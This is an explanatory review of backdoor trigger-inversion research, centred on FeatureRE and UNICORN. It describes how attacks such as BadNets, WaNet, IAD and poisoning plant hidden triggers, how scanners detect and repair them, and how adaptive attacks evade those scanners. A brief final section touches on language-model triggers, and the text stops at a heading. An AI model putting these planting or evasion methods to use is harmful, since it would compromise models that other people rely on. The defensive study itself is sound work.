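# Shiqing Ma and colleagues on recovering backdoor triggers: FeatureRE and UNICORN

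## Before 2022: recovering triggers on the assumption that they are patches

A backdoor, also called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a neural network. The network works normally unless its input contains a particular change, called the trigger, which makes it give the answer the attacker chose. Trigger inversion, or reverse-engineering, means using optimization to try to reconstruct the trigger from the trained network and a few clean inputs.

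Until 2022, most inversion methods for image classifiers looked for only one kind of trigger, a small patch of pixels that stays the same from image to image. Two papers tried to remove that restriction. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) presented FeatureRE, and *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) presented a more general method. Zhenting Wang is the first author of both papers and Shiqing Ma is the last. To understand what they changed, the reader needs to know the attack, the defender's position and the method they started from.

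### How a backdoor gets in, and what the defender has

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced what became the standard example in *BadNets*. They trained a classifier of US street signs that labels a stop sign correctly, but labels it a speed-limit sign if it has a yellow Post-it note on it. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. A customer who tests such a model on held-out photographs sees nothing wrong, because none of the photographs includes the note.

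An attacker can plant a backdoor in two ways. The first is to slip altered images into the training set, so that the victim unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. This can take very few images. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added 115 to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000, and the trigger then worked more than 80% of the time. The second is to supply the victim with a backdoored model. Training is expensive, so many users have a cloud provider train their model or download one that somebody else has trained. A malicious supplier controls everything, including the training procedure and the weights.

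In the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers, the defender has the full model and a small set of correctly labelled clean images, ten per class by default. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, that is 100 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set. The defender has no example of the trigger and does not know whether one exists or, if so, which class it makes the model predict.

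That position rules out some other defences. Data-cleaning methods, such as activation clustering (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*), look for poisoned samples in the training set. They don't help someone who never sees that set, or whose supplier tampered with the model after training. Run-time screening checks each input as it arrives. In the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues object that such checks slow the system down and depend on assumptions about the attack. Their example is STRIP, a well-known screen, which misses triggers that are near the centre of the image or overlap the main object.

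The defender runs inversion once, before deployment, and it does not depend on how the backdoor was inserted. It also produces a working trigger, which the defender can use to filter inputs or repair the model.

### Neural Cleanse

Most later inversion methods descend from *Neural Cleanse* (2019), by Bolun Wang (not Zhenting Wang), Yao and colleagues. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut. Getting a clean model to classify every image of a cat, truck or ship as "frog" takes a large change to the images, but if the model has a backdoor leading to "frog", the change need be no larger than the trigger.

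To search for such a change, the method writes a triggered image x′ as

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

where x is the clean image, t is the pattern, an image of the same size holding the trigger's colours, and m is the mask, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. The multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a candidate label y, the method then solves

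minimize over m and t: loss(model(x′), y) + λ · |m|

over the available clean images. The loss is small when the model assigns the altered images to y. The term |m| is the sum of all the entries in the mask, so it penalizes large triggers, and λ sets how heavily. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean images to y. Because the mask can take values between 0 and 1, ordinary gradient descent can shrink it little by little.

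The search runs once per label and produces a mask each time. Some change will push almost any model to almost any label, so the method looks for a mask that is abnormally small. It measures how far each mask's size is from the median size and divides that distance by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. A label counts as infected if its mask is smaller than the median and this ratio is above 2.

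As an invented example, suppose nine clean labels of a ten-class model need masks of size 60, 65, 70 and so on up to 100, while the tenth needs only 9. The median is 77.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5, which becomes 18.5 when multiplied by the standard constant 1.4826. The tenth label therefore scores 68.5 / 18.5, or about 3.7, and the method flags the model. If the tenth mask had size 55, it would still be the smallest, but its score would be 1.2 and the model would pass as clean.

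On the attacks of its day this worked. Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, for digits, traffic signs and faces, and all six scored above 3 while their clean counterparts stayed below 2. They also repaired the models by retraining them briefly on clean images, a fifth of which carried the reconstructed trigger with the correct label. The planted trigger's success rate fell from 97% or more to under 7%. (The ten-images-per-class setting came later. Both the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers call it common practice and cite *Neural Cleanse* for it, but the experiments in *Neural Cleanse* fed the training set into the search.)

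The reconstructed trigger need not be the planted one. For a white square on traffic signs, with a mask of size 16, the search returned a similar square of size 14.7 in the same place. For a face-recognition model with a trigger of size 3,481, it returned one of size 311 that looked different and was in a different part of the image. The model had learned to react to patterns other than the planted trigger, and the search found the smallest one that worked. Successful inversion can therefore mean finding any working trigger or finding the planted one, and measuring only how often the reconstructed trigger works does not distinguish between the two.

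### The two assumptions, and the attacks that break them

The formula uses one m and one t for all images, so it assumes that the attacker's trigger is a fixed pattern. The penalty on |m| and the outlier test together also assume that the trigger is small.

*Neural Cleanse* tested how large a trigger could be before detection failed. On 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged a white square step by step, and the method failed once the square grew beyond 14 × 14, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how large the masks for clean labels are. With 1,283 faces to tell apart, the method still caught triggers covering 39% of the image. Wang and colleagues argued that people notice large triggers, but added that there might be ways to make a trigger both larger and less obvious. Such ways do exist, and several became the test cases for FeatureRE and UNICORN.

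The BadNets attack in those later experiments is the easy case. Its trigger is a fixed 3 × 3 yellow patch in an upper corner, covering 9 of 1,024 positions (under 1%).

Blend, from Chen and colleagues, faintly mixes a fixed picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, into the whole photograph by computing α · k + (1 − α) · x, where k is the picture, x the photograph and α the blend ratio. This is the Neural Cleanse formula with every entry of the mask set to α. The pattern is fixed, but at a ratio of 0.2 the mask's entries add up to about 205, more than those of the mask for the 14 × 14 square.

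Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added a faint wave of light and dark stripes to the image, an attack later papers call SIG. The wave is also the same every time and changes nearly every pixel. Because it adds to the pixel values instead of replacing them, the mask formula can only approximate it.

Photo filters also violate the first assumption. The later experiments use Instagram filters such as Nashville, Kelvin and 1977, which recolour almost all of the 1,024 positions. A pixel's new colour depends on its old one, so no single t can describe the change. Setting the mask to 1 everywhere does not help, because x′ then equals t and nothing of the original photograph remains.

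*WaNet* (2021), by Tuan Anh Nguyen and Anh Tuan Tran, warps the image slightly and smoothly, which networks detect more easily than people do. The change to each pixel depends on its neighbours, so the difference between the clean and warped versions varies from image to image. The input-aware dynamic attack (IAD), also by Nguyen and Tran, departs furthest from a fixed pattern. A second network generates a trigger for each image, and training penalizes it for giving two images the same trigger. BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. In the UNICORN experiments it leaves 5 bits per colour channel, or 32 levels instead of the usual 256, and smooths the result by dithering.

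Clean-label attacks are defined by how the attacker poisons the training data, not by what the trigger looks like. The attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone, so a person checking the data finds no mislabelled pictures. But the model can then learn the class from the images' ordinary content and ignore the trigger. According to *UltraClean* (2023), the label-consistent attack addresses this by first making the images hard to classify, for example by using a generative network to blend them towards another class, so that the trigger becomes the easiest clue. SIG in its original form is also clean-label, but Barni and colleagues had to alter at least a fifth of the target class before it worked well on handwritten digits.

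| Attack | What the trigger does | Same pattern for every image? | Small? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Pastes a 3 × 3 patch | Yes | Yes |
| Blend | Mixes in a faint picture | Yes | No |
| SIG | Adds a faint wave | Yes | No |
| Photo filter | Recolours the image | No | No |
| WaNet | Warps the image | No | No |
| IAD | Generates a new trigger per image | No | Not necessarily |
| BppAttack | Reduces the colour levels | No | No |
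| Clean-label | Depends on the trigger chosen | Depends | Depends |

The outlier test also depends on most labels being clean. This is true for an all-to-one backdoor, which sends every class to a single target label. When Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs, the test mostly stopped working, although the search still recovered the triggers. An all-to-all backdoor, which sends each class to a different label, leaves no clean label for comparison.

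Smallness was what distinguished a planted trigger from a transformation that happens to fool a clean model. If the search can range freely over filters, warps and other changes to the image, an optimizer can find a transformation that drives even a clean model to any label. A method that drops the assumption of smallness therefore needs another way to identify planted triggers.

### Ma's earlier work on both sides

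Ma had helped build several of these triggers. The Trojaning attack (2018), which Ma co-authored, did not need the victim's training data. It designed a patch to excite particular neurons inside the network, then tied those neurons to the target label. Patch inversion could still detect this attack, which produced the 3,481-pixel trigger that Neural Cleanse shrank to 311 pixels. DFST (2021), which Ma also co-authored, was harder for patch inversion because it uses a generative network to repaint the image in another style, changing almost every pixel. BppAttack (2022) is by Zhenting Wang, Juan Zhai and Ma, who also wrote UNICORN with a fourth author.

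Over the same years Ma co-wrote scanners, programs that inspect a model for backdoors. ABS (2019) stimulates neurons inside the network and looks for ones that push the output to a single label when their activation is within a narrow range. The same paper introduced the filter attack. K-arm (2021) shortens the search. Neural Cleanse needed 5.2 hours for the model with 1,283 faces because it ran a full search for every label, whereas K-arm chooses among labels as a gambler chooses among slot machines, concentrating on the ones that look promising. When reconstructing the trigger, ABS and K-arm both still assume that it is a small fixed pattern, as does TABOR (2020), a refinement of Neural Cleanse by Wenbo Guo and others outside Ma's circle.

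The last of these scanners before FeatureRE addressed triggers that occur by accident in clean models. It was introduced in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), which Ma and Zhenting Wang co-authored. The method inverts a trigger that turns one class into another, then checks whether the trigger consists of anything more than the natural differences between the two classes. For example, a trigger that turns deer into horses merely by removing antlers is not evidence of a backdoor. On complex attacks, including filters, the method reached 80–88% accuracy, compared with 50–70% for three earlier scanners. In rounds 2 to 4 of the competition run by TrojAI, the US research programme that also funded FeatureRE and UNICORN, it removed 78–100% of the false alarms but missed up to 30% more of the backdoored models.

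This improved how candidates were judged more than how they were found, and the search still produced one universal pattern for all images. FeatureRE and UNICORN changed the search. FeatureRE takes its constraint from the network's inner activations, and UNICORN also looks for the kind of space in which the attacker planted the trigger. Ma was at Rutgers University for both papers and is now an associate professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, according to the university's staff page *Shiqing Ma*.

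## 2022: FeatureRE searches the model's inner activations

An image classifier turns a photograph into a label through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. Neural Cleanse searched for triggers in the pixels, but in the FeatureRE paper, Wang and colleagues searched in the activations near the end of the network. A photo filter changes almost every pixel by a different amount. But if a model has learned to recognize the filter, its later layers must represent the filter's presence somehow, and that representation may be much simpler than the change to the pixels.

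A rule such as "the trigger must be small" makes sense for pixels, which have a fixed range and a visible meaning, but not for activations, which have neither. Even an activation's scale is arbitrary, because in many networks one can double the output of one layer and halve the weights of the next without changing the network's final output. A search over activations therefore needs a constraint that comes from the backdoor itself.

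### A few activations that hardly vary

A trigger works on pictures of a cat, a ship or a truck, so the model must react to it regardless of the rest of the picture. Wang and colleagues inferred that the trigger pushes a small group of activations to nearly constant values. Once the group has those values, the model outputs the target label regardless of the other activations.

Take an invented layer with only four activations. A photo of a cat produces (3, 1, 0, 4) and a photo of a truck produces (0, 6, 2, 1). With the trigger added, they produce (3, 1, 5, 2) and (0, 6, 5, 2), and the model labels both "frog". The first two numbers still depend on the picture, but the last two are now always 5 and 2. A mask m = (0, 0, 1, 1) marks the two positions that matter, and a pattern t holds their values. The backdoor then corresponds to the set

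H = {a : m · a = m · t}

which contains every activation vector a whose last two entries are 5 and 2.

The paper loosely calls H a hyperplane. A hyperplane in four dimensions is defined by one linear equation and has three dimensions, but H is defined by two equations and has two dimensions. In a layer of 8,000 activations, a mask covering 5% would fix 400 of them. The paper also describes the backdoor activations as "orthogonal" to the others, but masked and unmasked positions are at right angles for any choice of mask, with or without a backdoor. The substantive claim is that the model outputs "frog" everywhere in H, regardless of the benign activations.

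To check this, Wang and colleagues planted six kinds of backdoor (BadNets, clean-label, filter, WaNet, SIG and IAD) in standard 18-layer classifiers (ResNet18) trained on CIFAR-10. They used SHAP, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, to pick the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Then they plotted the last convolutional layer's response to each image in three dimensions. Two axes showed the main directions in which clean images vary, and the third showed the overall size of the selected neurons' activations. Most triggered images had similar values on the third axis and formed a flat sheet, while the clean images did not form one.

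This is weaker evidence than the definition of H requires. The third axis shows only the length of a group of activations, treated as a vector, and vectors of equal length can differ in every entry, as (5, 2) and (2, 5) do. Selecting the neurons also required the real trigger, which a defender does not have.

### How the search works

FeatureRE splits the model in two. The first part, A, runs from the image to the last convolutional layer, and the second, B, runs from there to the label. FeatureRE patches a clean image's activations, a = A(x), with the formula that Neural Cleanse applied to pixels: (1 − m) · a + m · t.

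If the search could choose t freely, it might settle on activation values that no image can produce. FeatureRE therefore derives t from images. It trains a second network F to play the part of the trigger. F is a U-Net, a type of network that takes in one image and outputs another. The pattern t is the average of the masked activations over the transformed images F(x). For a candidate label y, the program solves

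minimize over F and m: loss(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), y)

under three limits:

- The mean squared difference between F(x) and x may be at most 0.15, measured after the usual rescaling of pixel values. On CIFAR-10 this allows a typical change of about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale.
- The standard deviation of the masked activations across the transformed images may be at most 0.25.
- The mask may cover at most 5% of the layer.

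The limit on the standard deviation applies the observation about H to the search. A masked activation passes if its values on three transformed images are 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, but fails if they are 1, 5 and 9, even though the average is the same. The limit on the image keeps a version of the old assumption that triggers are small. The number of altered pixels no longer matters, but FeatureRE still relies on the attacker wanting the altered image to look like the original.

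The program makes up to 400 passes. In each pass, it adjusts F and then m by gradient descent. Whenever the current solution exceeds a limit, it adds a penalty, whose weight it tunes during the run.

When the search ends, FeatureRE patches the activations of clean images with t and measures the share of images that B assigns to the target label. If the share is above 80%, it flags that pair of source and target classes and reports the model as backdoored. Because this threshold is absolute, FeatureRE doesn't need most labels to be clean, unlike the Neural Cleanse outlier test, which compares labels with one another.

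The 80% refers to patched activations, however. The program does not run F(x) through the whole model to see whether the label changes, and the result could differ because F also alters the unmasked activations and brings the masked ones only near t. A flag therefore means that a small group of activations controls the output and that altered images bring those activations close to the required values. The defender may still lack an image transformation that works 80% of the time.

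The appendix adds two borrowed components. One is the K-arm scheduler, which Shen, Liu and colleagues presented in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021). It lets FeatureRE avoid a full search of every pair of source and target classes (CIFAR-10 has 90 pairs). With the scheduler, scanning a ResNet18 took an average of 531 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 8,935 seconds, about two and a half hours, for a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection.

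The other component is the symmetric-differencing filter from Ma's earlier work, which discards triggers that consist of natural differences between classes. A search without a tight size limit needs such a filter to avoid false alarms. In *EX-RAY*, which describes the same technique, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) let the older scanner ABS look for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, and it raised false alarms on more than 400 of 552 clean models. Wang and colleagues do not report results for FeatureRE without the filter, so it is unclear how much of FeatureRE's low false-alarm rate comes from the constraint on activations.

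### Detection results

Wang and colleagues tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 models for each of four attacks on CIFAR-10. They compared FeatureRE with ABS, TABOR, K-arm and DeepInspect, an inversion method that trains a generative network to produce triggers. The table shows how many of the 20 backdoored models each method detected, with false alarms in the last row.

| Attack | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-arm | FeatureRE |
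|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 18 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Photo filter | 13 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 18 |
| WaNet | 11 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| IAD | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 19 |
| Clean models flagged (of 20) | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Across clean and backdoored models, FeatureRE's accuracy was 98% on BadNets, 93% on filters, 93% on WaNet and 95% on IAD. It was 90% on WaNet models for handwritten digits and 90% on those for traffic signs, with ten backdoored and ten clean models in each set. Its average over these six set-ups was 93%, compared with 59–77% for the other four methods.

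The comparison was somewhat unfair to K-arm, which scored zero on filter triggers, because Shen and colleagues had put those triggers outside its scope. But they had counted input-aware triggers as within scope, and K-arm caught only 2 of the 20 models with those triggers.

The false-alarm counts are the same for all four attacks, which suggests that the tests all used the same 20 clean models. One false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 25%, and the paper has no error bars. On IAD, FeatureRE caught 19 models and the other methods caught at most 4, a difference far too large to be chance.

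FeatureRE also did better than ULP and Meta-classifier, two detectors trained on collections of clean and backdoored models. On one set of 20 WaNet models, FeatureRE detected 17 and ULP detected 1. On another set, FeatureRE detected 18 with no false alarms, while Meta-classifier detected 16 with four false alarms.

In smaller tests of further attacks, with ten backdoored models per attack, FeatureRE detected all ten models with SIG, nine with an all-to-all backdoor and eight with a clean-label one. On larger photographs, with five backdoored models per attack, it detected three each for clean-label and all-to-all backdoors, and four or five for every other attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that clean-label attacks mix backdoor features with ordinary ones. The clean-label backdoor was also less reliable, working on 87% of triggered images.

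Cutting the model at the last convolutional layer instead of the ninth raised average accuracy over the four main attacks from 86.5% to 94.75%, which fits earlier findings that deeper layers separate features more cleanly. Accuracy dropped significantly with fewer than ten clean images per class, possibly because the search overfitted, and hardly changed with more than ten.

The three limits had less effect. When the researchers varied them one at a time on IAD models, accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%. Looser limits let FeatureRE catch more backdoors but also caused more false alarms. With an image-change limit of 0.35 instead of 0.15, it caught all 20 backdoored models but flagged three clean ones.

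None of these counts shows whether FeatureRE finds the planted trigger or just another one that works. For filter, Blend and SIG backdoors, Wang and colleagues compared the planted and reconstructed triggers on nine images and found them close in feature space. They presented pictures but reported no measured distance, so this evidence is only suggestive. Their repair experiments provide more direct evidence.

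### Repair by flipping signs

Once FeatureRE has found a mask, it can disable the backdoor without retraining by multiplying every masked activation by −1. In the four-number example, (3, 1, 5, 2) becomes (3, 1, −5, −2), which lies outside H, so B no longer receives the combination that led it to output "frog". The flip applies to all inputs, including clean ones, so the model keeps its accuracy only if it makes little use of those activations for ordinary classification.

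Wang and colleagues used FeatureRE to repair models with filter, WaNet and IAD backdoors on CIFAR-10, and with WaNet backdoors on digits and traffic signs. The planted trigger's mean success rate fell from 96.76% to 0.26%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. Two earlier methods that adjust the model's weights, NAD and I-BAU, left mean success rates of 40.14% and 7.29% with the same ten images per class, and both reduced accuracy more. FeatureRE's repair also worked on the harder cases, cutting the success rate from 87% to 2.6% for the clean-label backdoor and from 92% to 1.2% for the all-to-all one.

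The mask has to be large enough to remove the backdoor. On WaNet models, flipping 1% of the layer left the attack's success rate at 58%, while flipping 2% reduced it to 0.5%. At 7%, benign accuracy began to drop, from about 91.8% to 90.1%.

These tests used the planted trigger, so they give better evidence than the pictures do that the search finds activations the real backdoor depends on. A control that flipped a random 5% of the layer would have made the case stronger, but the paper has none.

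### Does every working backdoor show this separation?

FeatureRE depends on the backdoor activations being separate from the benign ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a successful attack always produces this separation in the last convolutional layer. They reason that if the layer mixed the two, the attacker would lose either benign accuracy or attack success.

They tested the argument with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. On CIFAR-10 models built to lack the separation, FeatureRE's accuracy fell to 65%, from 98% on ordinary BadNets models. A detector that flags nothing would score 50%. If the false-alarm rate stayed at one in 20, FeatureRE caught only about a third of the backdoored models. However, the adaptive attack also lowered the models' accuracy on clean inputs to 87.36%, from 94.34% for BadNets, and its success rate to 93.67%, from 99.98%.

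Wang and colleagues take this drop in performance as confirmation of their argument. But the experiment tests only one way of removing the separation, on one dataset and one architecture, while their claim covers every possible attack. Another attacker might find a way that reduces performance less. The result could even count against the claim, since a backdoor that works 94% of the time is successful by most standards, and more reliable than the clean-label backdoor in the same paper. The seven-point loss in benign accuracy is a more serious drawback for the attacker, although customers would notice it only if they knew what accuracy to expect.

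Later work gives further reasons for doubt. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) recounts that Qi and colleagues built two attacks as counter-examples to the related assumption that triggered and clean images form separate clusters in feature space. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, a 2024 paper that Ma co-authored, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues scored well-known attacks on the angle between the training's weight updates for the backdoor and those for the ordinary task, and on how linearly the neurons behind the backdoor respond to small disturbances.

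BadNets scored high on both properties. A composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image content, scored low on both, and its angle was almost the same as a clean model's. The attacked model had 92% benign accuracy, compared with 94% for the clean model, and the attack worked 94% of the time. This shows that, at least by these measures, a backdoor can overlap with ordinary features with much less loss of performance than the adaptive attack on FeatureRE suffered. It does not directly refute the claim, because Zhang and colleagues did not run FeatureRE and neither property measures whether a few activations stay constant.

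## 2023: UNICORN also searches for the space in which the trigger was planted

FeatureRE describes a backdoor by its effect inside the model and lets a neural network determine the trigger's form. In UNICORN, Wang and colleagues instead described the trigger itself. They kept the mask and pattern of Neural Cleanse but assumed that the attacker may have applied them to another representation of the image, so the search has to find both that representation and the trigger.

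### One formula for many triggers

The paper defines a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · t)

The function φ converts the image x from pixels to another representation, and φ⁻¹ converts it back, so that φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x. The mask m and pattern t work as before, but on the new representation. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the formula is the same as Neural Cleanse's.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and φ(a, b) = (a + b, a − b) converts them to their sum and difference. The trigger replaces the difference with 0. The image (0.9, 0.1) becomes (1.0, 0.8) in the new representation, the trigger changes this to (1.0, 0), and converting back gives (0.5, 0.5). By the same steps, (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.4, 0.4). The trigger makes the same edit to both images in the new representation, but it darkens the first pixel by 0.4 in one image and brightens it by 0.2 in the other,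 so no fixed patch describes it.

Wang and colleagues sort the attacks they tested into four spaces. Patches, Blend and SIG belong to pixel space, three Instagram filters (1977, Kelvin and Moon) to signal space, WaNet to feature space and BppAttack to numerical space. The FeatureRE paper counted filters as feature-space triggers, so results for "feature space" in the two papers cover different attacks. The grouping only organizes the results, since UNICORN runs the same search on every model and does not report which of the four spaces the trigger belongs to.

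The definition also covers more than planted triggers, because φ⁻¹ only has to undo φ on unedited images. For example, φ could keep the picture and append one extra number, always 0, while φ⁻¹ returns the original picture if that number is 0 and a picture of a frog if it is 1. This pair meets the condition, and setting the extra number to 1 is a fixed edit to a single number. Any change to an image fits the formula in this way, so the constraints on the search are needed to separate planted triggers from other changes.

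### The search and its limits

UNICORN trains two U-Nets, P to play the part of φ and Q to play the part of φ⁻¹. For each candidate label y, it solves

minimize over P, Q, m, t and m′: loss(model(x′), y)

where x′ = Q((1 − m) · P(x) + m · t), and m′ is a second mask that covers activations inside the model. The loss depends on how the whole model responds to the altered image and not, as in FeatureRE, on patched activations.

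Without further limits, such a search would also succeed on clean models. Universal adversarial patches are patterns computed to fool a given model on many different images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) calls them "ghost" backdoors because they exist whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, note that simply minimizing the loss for the target class produces random-looking adversarial noise.

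UNICORN therefore imposes four limits:

- **Invertibility.** Q(P(x)) must be within 0.01 of x. This applies only to unedited images, so Q remains free to treat edited ones differently.
- **Mask size.** The mask m may cover at most 10% of the new representation.
- **Visual similarity.** The altered image must score above 0.85 on SSIM, a measure that compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical.
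- **Disentanglement.** A group of activations from the triggered image, covering at most 10% of the last convolutional layer, must lead to the target label even when all the other activations come from a different image.

The last limit adapts FeatureRE's observation that a few activations control the output. In the invented four-number layer used to explain FeatureRE, a cat with the trigger produced (3, 1, 5, 2) and a clean truck produced (0, 6, 2, 1). UNICORN would keep the truck's first two numbers, replace its last two with those from the triggered cat to get (0, 6, 5, 2), and require the answer "frog" again. A change that only makes the cat look more frog-like to the model tends to fail this test, because it relies on activations throughout the layer and the swap replaces most of them.

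UNICORN's test is fairly lenient. It accepts a loss below 0.5 on the mixed activations, which for the usual cross-entropy loss means giving the target label a probability above about 61%. FeatureRE also required the masked activations to be nearly the same in every image. In the UNICORN paper, Wang and colleagues again describe this as a property of backdoors, but UNICORN's loss has no term that enforces it.

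They call the principle behind the disentanglement limit "Corollary 1", although it doesn't follow from a theorem. Their argument is much the same as in the FeatureRE paper, but they add a test. They took a ResNet18 with a patch backdoor, kept the activations tied to the trigger and replaced the others with activations from 100 random clean images. The model still chose the target label 95.32% of the time.

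This is good evidence for patches, but they are the easy case. As with FeatureRE, an attacker may be able to avoid the separation, and Wang and colleagues do not report testing UNICORN against an adaptive attack.

### How often the recovered triggers work

The main measure in the UNICORN experiments is ASR-Inv, the share of images carrying the recovered trigger that the model assigns to the target label. The researchers measured it on test images that the search had not used. They applied eight attacks to eight network architectures on CIFAR-10 and to three on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, for a total of 88 combinations across nine distinct architectures. Every planted trigger worked more than 95% of the time.

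UNICORN's triggers worked 96.37% of the time on average for pixel-space attacks, 96.55% for filters, 95.55% for WaNet and 93.92% for BppAttack. The headline figure of 95.60% is the mean of these four. The lowest single result was 82.29%, for BppAttack on a MobileNetV2.

On ResNet18 models for CIFAR-10, the researchers compared UNICORN with Neural Cleanse, K-arm, TABOR and a method by Xiaoling Hu and others (2022). Hu's method adds a topological term and a diversity term to the search for a patch. The table gives ASR-Inv in percent.

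| Attack | Neural Cleanse | K-arm | TABOR | Topological | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.4 | 89.5 | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.6 |
| Blend | 90.8 | 88.2 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 99.7 |
| SIG | 89.7 | 91.3 | 86.9 | 89.3 | 99.2 |
| 1977 filter | 63.6 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 69.9 | 96.5 |
| Kelvin filter | 67.5 | 63.5 | 65.0 | 67.2 | 94.6 |
| Moon filter | 73.9 | 72.9 | 68.0 | 70.9 | 97.5 |
| WaNet | 61.9 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 62.1 | 99.9 |
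| BppAttack | 55.8 | 59.8 | 49.0 | 60.2 | 99.3 |

The older methods did well when the trigger was a fixed pattern but scored 15 to 45 points lower on other triggers. UNICORN did about equally well on all of them.

Neither this comparison nor the detection test includes FeatureRE. In the detection test, UNICORN flagged a model if the recovered trigger for any label worked more than 90% of the time. The test used 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 models for each of three attacks. The counts for K-arm and TABOR are identical to those in the FeatureRE paper, which suggests that both papers used the same models. If so, FeatureRE's results from that paper can be compared with UNICORN's. The next table shows how many of the 40 models each method classified correctly for each attack.

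| Method | Patch | Photo filter | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 38 | 21 | 27 |
| K-arm | 40 | 20 | 29 |
| TABOR | 37 | 22 | 20 |
| Topological | 37 | 23 | 28 |
| FeatureRE | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| UNICORN | 38 | 39 | 37 |

UNICORN's accuracy was 95.0% for patches, 97.5% for filters and 92.5% for WaNet. It classified 114 of 120 models correctly, one more than FeatureRE, so searching for a representation made no measurable difference to detection on these attacks. K-arm was still the best method for patches. UNICORN flagged one clean model, so its false-alarm rate is as uncertain as FeatureRE's.

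The 90% threshold may suit ResNet18 better than other networks. In 5 of the 88 combinations, the recovered trigger worked less than 90% of the time, so the same rule would have classified those models as clean. They include WaNet models with two of the eight CIFAR-10 architectures.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the programme that funded the work, cites the 95.60% figure and calls UNICORN "a robust solution". However, all eight attacks send every image to a single target label, and none generates a new trigger for each image. They do not include the input-aware attack (IAD), on which FeatureRE had its clearest lead over older methods. IAD would have been a harder test of the assumption that the trigger is one fixed edit in some representation.

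### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues tested how much the disentanglement limit matters by removing it and rerunning the search on EfficientNetB0 models. They reported that average ASR-Inv fell from 94.25% to 64.56% (the eight published figures average 65.0%). It fell for every attack, including the plain patch, for which it dropped from 98.95% to 68.08%.

This result seems strange, because removing a limit gives the search more triggers to choose from, so the best one should fool the model at least as often on the images used for the search. The most likely explanation is overfitting. With only 100 images to learn from, P and Q can learn changes that work on those images but fail on new ones, and mixing in activations from other images may prevent this. The search may also have got stuck more often. Success rates on the 100 images would help distinguish between these explanations,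 but the paper does not give them.

The limit did little without a flexible representation. When the researchers added it to Neural Cleanse, ASR-Inv on 1977-filter backdoors rose from 63.63% to 70.35%. Detection accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.0%, which means one more model out of 40 was classified correctly.

Without the limit on visual similarity, the search produced images so degraded that their main content was hard to make out. A defender might accept such a trigger if it revealed the backdoor, but an attacker is unlikely to have planted it. Some evidence suggests that visual similarity does not always rule out natural features. In a small experiment on handwritten digits, *Universal Soldier* (2023) removed the limit on mask size and kept only a reward for similarity. The search found features of the trigger for the backdoored class, and features typical of the class for clean classes.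 The paper cautions that in traffic signs or larger datasets, natural features may be strong enough to fool the model with a change about as small as a trigger.

This flexibility makes UNICORN slower. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse on a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10, though Wang and colleagues suggest that the K-arm scheduler and lower-precision arithmetic would speed it up. Computing the disentanglement loss takes only 0.36 seconds. The researchers considered using another known sign of backdoors, shortcuts in the pattern of connections between neurons, but extracting it takes 373 seconds per model, and the search would have to repeat that at every step.

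The researchers also adapted UNICORN to encoders, networks that learn from unlabelled images to turn a picture into a list of numbers. Other people then build classifiers on these encoders. The BadEncoder attack plants a backdoor in an encoder, and classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor. Because an encoder has no labels, UNICORN looked for a trigger that makes images resemble a reference picture of the target class. In classifiers built on the encoder, the recovered triggers worked 97.01% of the time on average, compared with 97.87% for the planted ones. This was an easy test, because the planted trigger was a white square and the researchers used the attacker's own target classes (airplane, truck and horse).

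Wang and colleagues left text models for later work, but suggest that words, tokens and embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside a model) could serve as the spaces for them. Other groups have since tried inversion on language models with different methods, such as *CSO-LLM* (2026), whose test triggers include the phrase "Tell me seriously".

### A working trigger may not be the planted one

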